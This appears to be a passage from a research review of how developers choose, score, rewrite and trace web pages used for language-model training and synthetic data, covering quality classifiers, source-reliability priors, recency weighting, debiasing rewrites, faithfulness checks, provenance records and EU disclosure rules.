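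All these experiments used pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so a live crawl might give different results. They also measured "quality" rather than truth. A crawler could instead use its three-page sample to estimate a site's reliability, but only if there is a good reliability test for single pages and reliability is about as consistent within a site as quality is.

### Why quality scores are no substitute

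The quality classifiers that developers already have respond strongly to style, which is a problem if they are also used to judge reliability. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles and instructed it to change only the presentation, not the information. Three widely used classifiers then scored both versions for educational value from 0 to 5.

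| Classifier | Average rise after rewriting | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 0.43 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 0.41 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.49 |

With the usual pass mark of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages failed in their original wording but passed after rewriting. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers tested. Some pages may have become more educational, since clear writing helps a reader. But rewriting a false claim in encyclopaedic prose does not make it true, and a developer who rewrites pages before filtering gives such claims a better chance of passing.

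The problem starts with the labels used to train these classifiers, which come from a large language model that tends to rate pages higher than people do. Three people rated each of 100 pages chosen by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, using the same criteria as the model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. These were the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

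Earlier research looked at whose writing such filters exclude. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), by Gururangan, Card and colleagues, applied a reconstruction of GPT-3's quality filter to American school newspapers. The filter preferred papers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, and its scores didn't match measures of factual accuracy. *AboutMe* (2024), by Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, used website owners' descriptions of themselves to compare ten filters. Some of the quality filters in effect selected pages by topic, and filters meant to keep English text missed English pages from some parts of the world.

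Newer classifiers give conflicting scores. In Ostendorff's data, the DCLM classifier gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, while a Nemotron classifier scored English sites higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.37. The two scores therefore can't both be accurate measures of reliability across languages.

### Ranking pages by who published them

A retriever can use information about the publisher directly. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply a page's similarity to the query by a number for its type of source, called a reliability prior:

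*score = similarity × reliability prior*

| Source type | Prior |
|---|---:|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated text | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated text | 0.30 |

Suppose a blog post has a similarity of 0.80 to a question about vaccines, and a peer-reviewed paper has a similarity of 0.60. A retriever that uses similarity alone ranks the blog post first. Multiplying each similarity by the source's prior gives the blog post 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 and the paper 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, so the paper ranks first. The blog post could not outrank this paper even with the maximum similarity of 1.

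The researchers tested the formula on 120 health documents and ten queries. The share of the top five results that were on topic rose from 48% to 72%. The priors contain no information about a document's topic, so they can improve topical relevance consistently only if the relevant documents in the collection tend to come from the source types with high priors. In a different collection, the same priors could rank relevant pages lower.

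The more important test used ten documents with false or misleading medical claims, which the researchers wrote to resemble the queries. Across the top five results for the ten queries, these documents took up 16 of the 50 places without the priors and 14 with them. Their number fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The effect may be weak partly because the method only reorders the 15 most similar documents. If few of those come from good sources, false documents can stay in the top five.

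The researchers chose the priors by judgement and did not check them against independent evidence of credibility. To see how much the exact values matter, they repeated the test on four queries with different gaps between the highest and lowest priors. The on-topic share rose from 50% to 55% with a gap of 0.25, and to 80% with both the original gap of 0.65 and a gap of 0.89. These results suggest that the method doesn't depend on precise values, but four queries are too few to be sure, and the researchers didn't test a different ranking of the source types.

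The priors also depend on accurate source labels. When the researchers gave false documents the label of a more trusted source, the method was less able to keep them out. On the web, a site can easily call itself an institute or a journal.

Other systems make similar assumptions. In one of its two test settings, *ReliableRAG* (2026) gives every Wikipedia passage a credibility score of 10 and every planted false passage a score of 1. It treats this setting as a best case. In the other setting, a model assigns the scores.

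*MIRAGE* (2026) limits how much damage a wrong prior can do. It scores single claims instead of pages, and most of the score depends on how many independent sources support a claim:

*support = ln(1 + number of sources)*

The first source adds 0.69 to a claim's score, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. The website's trust level can change the score by at most 0.35. A claim on two little-trusted sites can therefore score higher than a claim on one highly trusted site, although a difference in trust can outweigh a third source. This scoring works well if the sources are independent, but a system that counted each of the Pravda network's sites as a separate source would give the network's claims very strong support.

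### Favouring newer pages

A prior based on the type of source doesn't account for a document's age. The 2011 Cochrane review on children's urinary infections and its 2019 update are equally reputable, so both get a prior of 0.95. Similarity to the question doesn't reliably separate old versions from new ones either. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose limit changes from 30 to 60 days. Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the limit.

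Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, adds a bonus for recent documents:

*score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age / half-life)*

The half-life is the time it takes for the bonus to halve. The standard setting of 14 days suits computer security, Grofsky's main subject, but is far too short for medicine. Suppose in 2023 the old Cochrane review has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and the update has 0.75. With a half-life of 14 days, both bonuses are practically zero, and the old review scores higher, 0.56 to 0.53. With a half-life of five years, the four-year-old update scores higher than the 12-year-old review, 0.70 to 0.62.

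Grofsky's results also depended on the settings. On descriptions of software vulnerabilities, ranking by similarity alone never put the newest relevant item in the top ten, while adding the recency bonus did so 60% of the time. On a large set of login records, the bonus worked every time after Grofsky tuned its weight for that collection, but never with the weight carried over from an artificial dataset.

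A recency bonus also lowers the rank of old pages that are still right. It is safer to penalise a page only when a newer version of the same document exists. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions, answered 90% of the questions in one test correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. Tracking versions suits policies, manuals and medical reviews, but it would not help with the pharmacist's post, which has no newer version.

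### What changes in a trained model

None of the tests described so far involved training a language model on the selected pages. CrediBench compared predicted ratings with experts' ratings, Ostendorff counted high-scoring pages in a simulation, the Wikipedia experiment compared classifier scores, and the tests of priors and recency bonuses recorded which documents a retriever ranked first. A better ranking should lead to better training examples, but these studies don't measure by how much.

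In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) chose training text by sites' positions in the network of links between them. Their main measure of a site's centrality is how often it lies on the shortest path of links between two other sites. Facebook, Google and YouTube score highest, so a central site is well connected but not necessarily reliable. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on different selections of text and gave them 23 tests.

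| Text selected | Average on all tests | Science and factual knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random pages | 39.8 | 34.2 |
| Half from central sites, half from fringe sites | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Pages with high quality scores | 42.3 | 38.9 |
| Half central, half fringe, with high quality scores | 43.8 | 39.7 |

Pages from fringe sites alone also raised the knowledge score to 35.4, while pages from central sites alone lowered it slightly, to 33.9. Obscure sites apparently contain facts that well-known sites lack. However, the gain from mixing central and fringe sites was only 0.1 points in smaller models. As with CRAFT's exam results, these scores don't measure whether a model learned false claims.

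A different approach keeps all the pages but tells the model where each one came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* puts the site's address in front of every document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, so that the finished model also works without addresses. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests after this training, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training on the same amount of text. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach the same score.

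When the researchers replaced each address with a random string, the average was again 56.7%, so the improvement did not depend on what the addresses meant. It evidently came from marking which documents belong together. The model may learn from the documents' content which groups are useful, or it may organise what it learns better. The researchers leave the explanation open.

One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model repeats common human misconceptions, and is the closest these experiments come to a test of reliability. The score rose from 35.2% to 38.5% with addresses. But it also rose to 37.8% with the extra text and no addresses, and the researchers trained each model only once, so the addresses may have contributed little to the improvement.

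Web addresses in the user's prompt had a clearer effect. On a test of common-sense questions, the model answered 60.9% correctly when the prompt began with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address made the model's text less toxic. Invented addresses such as "factquizmaster.com" also improved the scores, so a model may respond to a name that sounds trustworthy even if the site doesn't exist.

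Other labels have had mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, while quality scores and topic labels brought no benefit. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that such labels can help if they are detailed enough. Fine-grained topic labels reduced the tokens needed to 80 billion, but coarse labels made no noticeable difference. Labelling sites only as "reliable" or "unreliable" might therefore be less useful than including the address itself. Developers can also attach dates, as Dhingra and colleagues did in 2022 to train models that take account of time.

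These experiments all involved pre-training. A developer making fine-tuning data could put the source page's address before each synthetic example, if the pipeline has kept it. Someone would still have to test whether the trained model then gives more weight to claims from good sources, and whether the effect lasts once the addresses are removed.

### Good pages on weak sites

Judging a page by its site means treating all of the site's pages alike. In Ostendorff's study, about half of the variation in quality scores was between pages on the same site, and a single score for the site captures none of that variation. Reliability may vary just as much. A newspaper with careful political reporting can still run a poorly checked health column, and the pharmacist's post was a fair account of the evidence when it appeared.

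Cut-offs make this worse, especially for unrated sites. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia et al., 2026) describes a system that writes reports on the trustworthiness of news articles. The system prefers sources with a trust score of at least 0.7 and gives unrated sites a score of 0. It uses the same ratings as CrediBench, which cover 11,520 sites. CrediBench's smallest monthly snapshot has 45 million sites, so this rule would treat more than 99.9% of them as completely untrustworthy.

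Supporters of source scores can reply that weighting sites instead of excluding them avoids most of this damage, because a good page on a weak site can still get through. They can also argue that few developers could verify millions of pages claim by claim, so a rough score for each site may be the only practical first step. A sensible compromise is to give unrated sites a middling weight and focus page-by-page checks on subjects where mistakes do the most harm, such as medicine.

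### Lost minority voices

Peer-reviewed papers, government sites and large newspapers don't represent everyone equally. A small language may have few of them, and people with a rare illness may share most of what they know in forums, which have a prior of only 0.40 in the reranking study. Where the state controls the press, a prior of 0.90 for government sites would also favour propaganda over the blogs of exiled journalists who contradict it.

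A source type that starts with a low weight can also remain stuck with it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried a version that adjusts the priors after each query, using their own labels as feedback. The priors for government and peer-reviewed sources rose. The program updated only the source types that reached the top five, and no blog did, so the prior for blogs stayed at 0.50. It would have stayed there even if one of the blogs had excellent information.

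Ostendorff warns that a crawler guided by classifier scores could collect less from languages, regions and kinds of text that the classifiers score poorly. A crawler could reserve part of its budget for broader exploration and monitor how much it collects in each language, but no experiment has yet shown how well this works. Filtering by content can also exclude some perspectives, as happened when FairFilter removed a page on Black history. SYNTH narrows the range of voices even further by relying on Wikipedia.

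A partial solution is to weight each source according to the question. For example, a medical review is a better source than a patients' forum on whether a drug works, but not on what it is like to take it for ten years. When a dispute is about values, a developer can balance the sides instead, as FARO does.

### Who rates the raters

Most site scores go back to a few organisations, such as NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, show how these organisations' opinions become training labels. To train a small model that scores the reliability of web text, they first gave each source a base score:

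*base score = 0.40 × Media Bias/Fact Check + 0.35 × Ad Fontes + 0.25 × NewsGuard*

They then deliberately damaged some of the texts and lowered their scores. A text with falsified numbers kept 50% of its base score, one with scrambled word order kept 55%, and one with common misspellings kept 85%. A model trained on these labels learns to treat untidy writing as a sign of unreliability, which is another form of the style problem in quality classifiers. The misspellings in the pharmacist's post would lower its score even in 2012, when its claim was sound.

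NewsGuard is the most disputed of these raters. American conservatives have accused it of marking down right-leaning outlets, which the company denies. In 2023, Lin, Lasser and colleagues, who compiled the ratings that both CrediBench and Alwasiak and colleagues use, reported a high level of agreement between different sets of ratings. This agreement makes it less likely that one organisation's preferences decide the result, but it can't rule out a preference that all the raters share.

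Blending ratings also limits each rater's influence. If the other two organisations give an outlet 0.9 and the cut-off is 0.7, NewsGuard could exclude the outlet under the formula in *TRACE* only by rating it below 0.1.

A harder problem is that many ratings mix accuracy with political slant. The experts behind CrediBench's scores judge bias as well as reliability. In the robots.txt study, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues counted a site as reputable only if Media Bias/Fact Check rated it highly for accuracy and also classed it as pro-science, least biased, or slightly left or right of centre. An accurate outlet with strong opinions fell into neither of the study's groups. A developer who used the same definition to choose source pages would exclude some accurate outlets because of their viewpoints.

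Developers can reduce this risk by using only the accuracy part of a rating, where the rater publishes it separately, and handling slant separately. They can also repeat the selection, leaving out one rater at a time, and list the sites whose status changes. People with different political views could then check a sample of factual claims from those sites against original documents. If an excluded outlet's claims were as accurate as those from included outlets, the developer would have good reason to overrule the rating.

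## Tests of repairs to the generated data

Some faulty pages will get through no matter how carefully a developer rates sites. The developer can still rewrite the text, generate several answers and keep the best one, generate data with more than one model, or check the claims against other sources. If a page later turns out to be wrong, the developer can delete the examples that came from it. Experiments on these repairs have mostly measured offensive language, privacy and variety, which are easier to score than accuracy.

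### Rewriting private and offensive text

Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, had a language model clean up text that would otherwise be unfit for training. (They are a different group from the developers of WebR.) WebR uses a page as raw material for something new, while this method changes each text as little as it can. Given a text *x*, the model writes a version *y* such that:

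*y meets the criterion, and the distance between x and y is as small as possible*

The criterion can be any property a test can verify. The Google DeepMind researchers chose the absence of private information and of offensive language.

For the privacy test, the researchers put 108 kinds of made-up personal data, such as passport numbers, into more than 20,000 sentences. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, replaced 99% of these items, while a commercial detection tool found 53%. The researchers also put the same numbers into sentences where they weren't private, so that a nine-digit passport number in one sentence was the volume of a Martian lake in another. Of the numbers that Gemini changed, 80% were private, compared with 52% of those that the tool flagged. Gemini had written the sentences, which may have made the test easier for it.

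A further test used descriptions of 10,000 invented companies and treated the name of each company's next chief executive as private. A model trained on the original text correctly answered 32% of questions about public facts and 26% of those about private ones. After training on the refined text, it scored 25% on public facts and 0% on private ones. The commercial tool had removed names whether or not they were private, so the model trained on its output scored 0% on both.

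The refined text replaced private names with invented ones. For example, Samuel Chen, a company's next head in the original, became Isabella Rodriguez. This is harmless when the company doesn't exist, but with real companies it would add false statements to the training data. Generic placeholders would have protected the names without adding errors, but the prompt had forbidden them.

For the test on offensive language, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues took 100,000 pairs of messages from the politics board of 4chan. An automatic service rated their average toxicity at 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. After Gemini rewrote them, the average fell to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations Gemini made up from scratch. The rewritten messages were about as varied as the originals and much more varied than the made-up ones.

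### Polite versions of false claims

The published examples suggest that removing insults does little to correct false claims. In one exchange, a 4chan user claimed that 49% of England was "leftist" and that no leftists had voted for Brexit, although polls after the referendum found that about a third of Labour's voters had backed it. The rewritten message drops the insults but keeps both claims, and its statement that 49% of voters "identify as left-leaning" sounds like a survey result.

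Slant sometimes disappears along with the offensive words. Another user's complaint about "fake refugees" became a neutral mention of the refugee situation. But in the same exchange, someone had accused an opponent of wanting the country to be "swarmed by foreigners", and in the new version the opponent is worried about immigration, nearly the opposite of the original accusation. A developer who checked only the toxicity score would miss this change in meaning and count the rewrite as a success.

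The researchers instructed Gemini to preserve any "true facts" in the messages and turn each into a question and answer. Gemini had to decide from memory what was true. The researchers then quizzed a small model on 5,000 of these questions. After training on the rewritten messages, it answered 92% correctly, more than before, so the useful content had evidently survived the rewriting.

Some of the quiz's "facts" are dubious, though. A user's argument that a mining tax would drive multinational companies to Africa became the question "Where do multinational mining companies operate?", with the answer "Africa". Another question is whether California "recently" introduced stricter gun control, with the answer yes. The message probably dates from November 2016, when Californians voted for new gun restrictions and legal marijuana in the same week. As with the pharmacist's post, the rewrite leaves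 out the date, and the claim was true only at that time.

### Neutral words in a slanted story

Wikipedia's editors have spent two decades removing slanted wording from articles, which gives researchers a large set of before-and-after examples. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) used these examples to test whether GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium could tell when a passage broke Wikipedia's neutrality rule. The best accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing, and including the full text of the rule in the prompt made no significant difference. ChatGPT 3.5 flagged bias too often and Mistral-Medium too rarely. Some mistakes came from reacting to single words. For example, the models flagged a sentence that only reported an advertisement's claim that Barack Obama was a hypocrite.

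GPT-4 was better at correcting passages that editors had already identified as biased. It removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but these made up only 37% of the words it removed. People recruited online judged its versions more neutral than the editors' versions about 70% of the time. They sometimes had good reason, as when an editor changed the claim that a herbal clinic "can treat" certain conditions to "treats", while one of GPT-4's versions had "claims to treat". But GPT-4 also improved grammar and style, which may have influenced the ratings.

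These are old models, and the experiment covered only biased wording. Wikipedia's rule also requires an article to give each view the prominence it has in reliable sources, which a model can't determine from a single passage.

A newer test covers more kinds of slant. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, started with 60 news articles and had a model produce 540 slanted versions without changing the facts. Some versions used more judgemental words. Others changed the subject of a sentence, for example from "The council closed the library" to "The library closed after a council vote", or moved favourable or unfavourable information to the top. Three Chinese models then read each version, described any slant they noticed, and rewrote the article to remove it. The table shows the share of slanting changes that the models reversed.

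| Kind of slant | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-Plus | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judgemental words | 4.7% | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Subject of the sentence | 6.1% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Order of information | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

Identifying the slant helped only a little. When a model correctly identified both the kind of slant and whom it favoured, it reversed just 7.1% of the changes. The models preserved the facts fairly well, scoring about 0.84 out of 1. They also reported slant where there was none. Kimi, the best at identifying slant, found a problem in 75% of the original articles.

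The reversal figures probably understate how well the models did, because the models never saw the original article and an article can have more than one neutral order. Liu doesn't explain how the scoring treated a rewrite that removed a slant in a different way. Even so, the figures for single words are so low that much of the slant probably remained.

*AutoJourn* (2026), which describes a system for generating news, reports a much better result with a different measure. It gives a "bias reduction" of 84.7% for a small model trained on Wikipedia's corrections, which is the relative fall in the probability of bias according to an automatic detector. A detector that reacts mainly to loaded words will give a better score once those words are gone, even if the story still opens with one side's complaint.

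Human readers may be harder to satisfy than models. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026), American conservatives rated opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. Replacing emotive words with milder ones did not change how trustworthy or complete they found the headlines, but a deeper rewrite that changed how the headline presented the issue improved their ratings. Six OpenAI models, asked to answer as conservative readers, all responded to the milder words. Although trust is not the same as neutrality, a developer who lets a model grade its own neutral rewrites could easily get too favourable a result.

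Neutral rewriting can also remove facts. *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025) had models rewrite biased paragraphs from news articles, with instructions to paraphrase biased quotations in milder language. If a minister calls migrants vermin, the word itself is newsworthy, and a model trained on the milder version would not learn that the minister used it.

Rewriting a single page cannot add what the page leaves out. For example, a landlords' association may describe a rent law in neutral words but never mention the tenants who would have lost their homes without it. To repair that omission, the developer would have to give the model a second page.

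### Keeping the best of several answers

Instead of repairing an answer, a developer can generate several and keep the one with the best score. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, call this "active inheritance", because the developer decides which traits the new model inherits:

*chosen answer = the candidate with the highest score for the desired trait*

For an unwanted trait such as toxicity, the developer keeps the candidate with the lowest score. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the least toxic of five models' answers to each prompt. When the model had several attempts at each prompt, the toxicity score of its worst answers fell from 71.7 to 42.7, a drop of 40%. Choosing among the same training answers at random lowered the score only to 70.5, so the improvement came from selecting for low toxicity. Selecting from ten answers by Llama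 2 alone lowered the score to 50.7.

When the researchers trained models on synthetic answers to harmless general prompts without such selection, toxicity rose in most cases, by up to 40%. They cite an earlier suggestion that fine-tuning makes models forget some of their safety training. The selected data may have partly taught the models to refuse, since one of the paper's examples of a less toxic answer is a refusal.

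The method can only choose from the candidate answers. Suppose a false page leads a model to repeat its claim in 60% of answers. If the developer samples five answers independently, at least one will avoid the claim 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). If the model repeats the claim in 98% of answers, which is quite possible when the prompt tells it to base the answer on the page, that figure drops to about 10%. The developer still has to recognise the right answer, and a toxicity score doesn't help with that.

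Generated data can be selected for truth when something other than the source page indicates what is true. The 2025 experiments on factuality fine-tuning used a model's internal state as that signal, but only for claims from the model's own memory. They did not test whether the signal would also identify a false claim that the model had just read on a web page.

### Several models reading one page

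A dataset generated by one model carries that model's habits in every example. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested whether mixing data from several models helps. They had either one Llama model or four models from different companies write new answers to the prompts in Dolly-15k, the hand-written dataset. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each set of new answers and on the original human answers.

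One measure was self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own text when it compares two summaries. A score of zero means no preference. This matters for training data because many pipelines use a model to decide which examples to keep.

| Training data, from small models or people | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| One generating model | 0.193 | 0.122 |
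| Four generating models | 0.159 | 0.115 |
| Human answers | −0.013 | 0.060 |

Most of the reduction came from fine-tuning itself, and the extra benefit of using four generators was small. Mixing generators had a clearer effect on variety. Training on one model's answers made the small Llama model's output slightly more predictable, while training on four models' answers made it less predictable. Human answers had by far the largest effect. When the four generators were large models, though, the 70-billion-parameter model became easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

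Schaffelder and Gatt did not measure factual accuracy, but mixing text from different generators could plausibly dilute faults that differ between them. In the biography experiments, training on their own text pushed Llama towards higher pay for men and a DeepSeek model towards higher pay for women, so mixing text from the two might bring pay closer to equal. Mixing would do less to reduce a leaning that most models share, such as the leftward leaning in the Supreme Court study.

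Using different models to generate data does not help if they are all given the same faulty page. Four models given the pharmacist's post would probably produce four well-written versions of the outdated claim, and a developer could mistake their agreement for confirmation. Developers could make better use of several models by having some answer the question without seeing the page, and sending the example to be checked when those answers contradict it.

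### Faithful to the page, but false

A training example is faithful if its source page supports it, and true if it matches the facts. Many automatic checks test only faithfulness, because the source page is already available. The table shows whether four possible answers based on the pharmacist's 2012 post would be faithful and true, taking the 2019 Cochrane review as the current evidence.

| Answer | Faithful? | True now? | Result of a faithfulness filter |
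|---|---|---|---|
| There is no good evidence that long-term antibiotics prevent repeat infections in children. | Yes | No | Kept |
| Long-term antibiotics may reduce repeat infections, but the benefit may be small. | No | Yes | Discarded |
| Long-term antibiotics prevent almost all repeat infections. | No | No | Discarded |
| In 2012, a pharmacist wrote that there was still no good proof that they work. | Yes | Yes | Kept |

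The filter checks each generated answer against the source page. It removes claims the model made up, but when the page is out of date, it keeps the outdated answer and removes the correct one. A stricter filter would not help, because the outdated answer matches the page.

The repair in the last row is inexpensive but partial. An answer that names its source and date stays true when the evidence changes. But the developer must have kept the date, and a model trained on many such answers might learn more about what websites have claimed than about medicine.

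To test whether a generated answer is true, a developer has to check it against sources other than the page it was based on. A program could split each answer into claims, search for other sources on each claim, exclude copies of the original page, and compare the dates of the remaining sources. The factuality experiments included a simple version of this test, which compared a model's biographies with Wikipedia, but the model had written them from memory rather than from a page that might contain errors.

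Excluding copies is the hard part. Sites that repeat a news agency's claim should count together as one source, as in *MIRAGE*'s scoring rule.

Even a good checker will reject some sound examples. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 examples are faulty, and that the checker removes 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. It discards 95 sound examples and leaves 865 examples, of which 10 (1.2%) are faulty. If half of the faulty examples contain claims so widely copied that the checker accepts all of them, 30 faulty examples remain among 885, or 3.4%. Of those 30, 25 contain widely copied errors, which are the most likely to have been in a model's pre-training data already.

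A claim's wording can also affect the verdict. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) describes tests in which language models were told to polish claims, for instance by correcting the grammar, while keeping the meaning. Some kinds of rewriting consistently changed automatic checkers' estimates of how likely the evidence was to support a claim. A developer could guard against this by checking each claim in several wordings.

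### Removing everything that came from a bad page

Developers will discover some errors only after the dataset is finished, when a journal retracts a paper or a site turns out to be a propaganda outlet. They then need to find every example that came from that source. The web address alone is not enough, because the page may have changed since the crawl and an example can depend on several pages or on an earlier example.

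| What to record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Web address, publication and capture dates, and a fingerprint of the exact text | To find examples from the faulty version and spare those from a corrected one |
| Every page in the prompt, and the passage used | To find examples in which the page played only a supporting part |
| Near-copies of the page elsewhere in the corpus | To find the same claim under other addresses |
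| Generating model, prompt and any earlier drafts or examples | To follow the claim through later rewriting |
| Examples dropped as duplicates | To restore a sound example that the faulty one displaced |
| Dataset version, and the models trained on it | To know which models have already learned the claim |

(A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from a text, which changes if the text does.)

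Suppose the pharmacist's post produced three examples, and a later step turned one of them into 20 variations. Searching for the post's address would find the three examples. If each variation is stored with a link to the example it was made from, the developer can follow the links to find the variations too, but with no record of their origin, they stay in the dataset. In SYNTH, searching by starting article would also miss some affected examples, because an answer can draw on a second passage from elsewhere in the collection.

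Deleting the examples doesn't change a model that has already trained on them. The most dependable fix for a fine-tuned model is to go back to the version from before fine-tuning and train it on the corrected dataset. This takes far less computation than repeating pre-training, which is one reason to keep good records for fine-tuning data even if the records for the pre-training corpus are poor.

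### What European law makes developers disclose

Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training content, including the data used for fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

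A company must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by the amount of content taken, from the websites it crawled or had crawled on its behalf. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. A retired pharmacist's personal site would rarely be large enough to appear.

The domain list does not cover ready-made public collections. Companies must name and link to each large public dataset in a separate section. As the form is worded, a developer who used C4 the way CRAFT does could name C4 without listing any of the websites in it.

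For synthetic data, the company must name the models that generated it, or describe them if they aren't on the market. It doesn't have to disclose which pages the models processed. The section also excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data". A developer might argue that this exclusion covers the kind of rewriting that Jiang, Araújo and colleagues tested, although the form's examples are image descriptions and similar labels.

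The European Commission decided against requiring a list of individual works because the law asks only for a summary and companies have trade secrets to protect. The form is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. Outsiders can use it to learn that a model was trained on the output of another named model, and which large sites its developer crawled, but they can't use it to trace an answer to a page.

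Early compliance was poor. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026, before enforcement began. They found only five documents, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best came from Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss project. In the worst, for Microsoft's Phi-4, the answer to a question about the use of public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft had not labelled that document as its official summary, so it may have been meant for something else.
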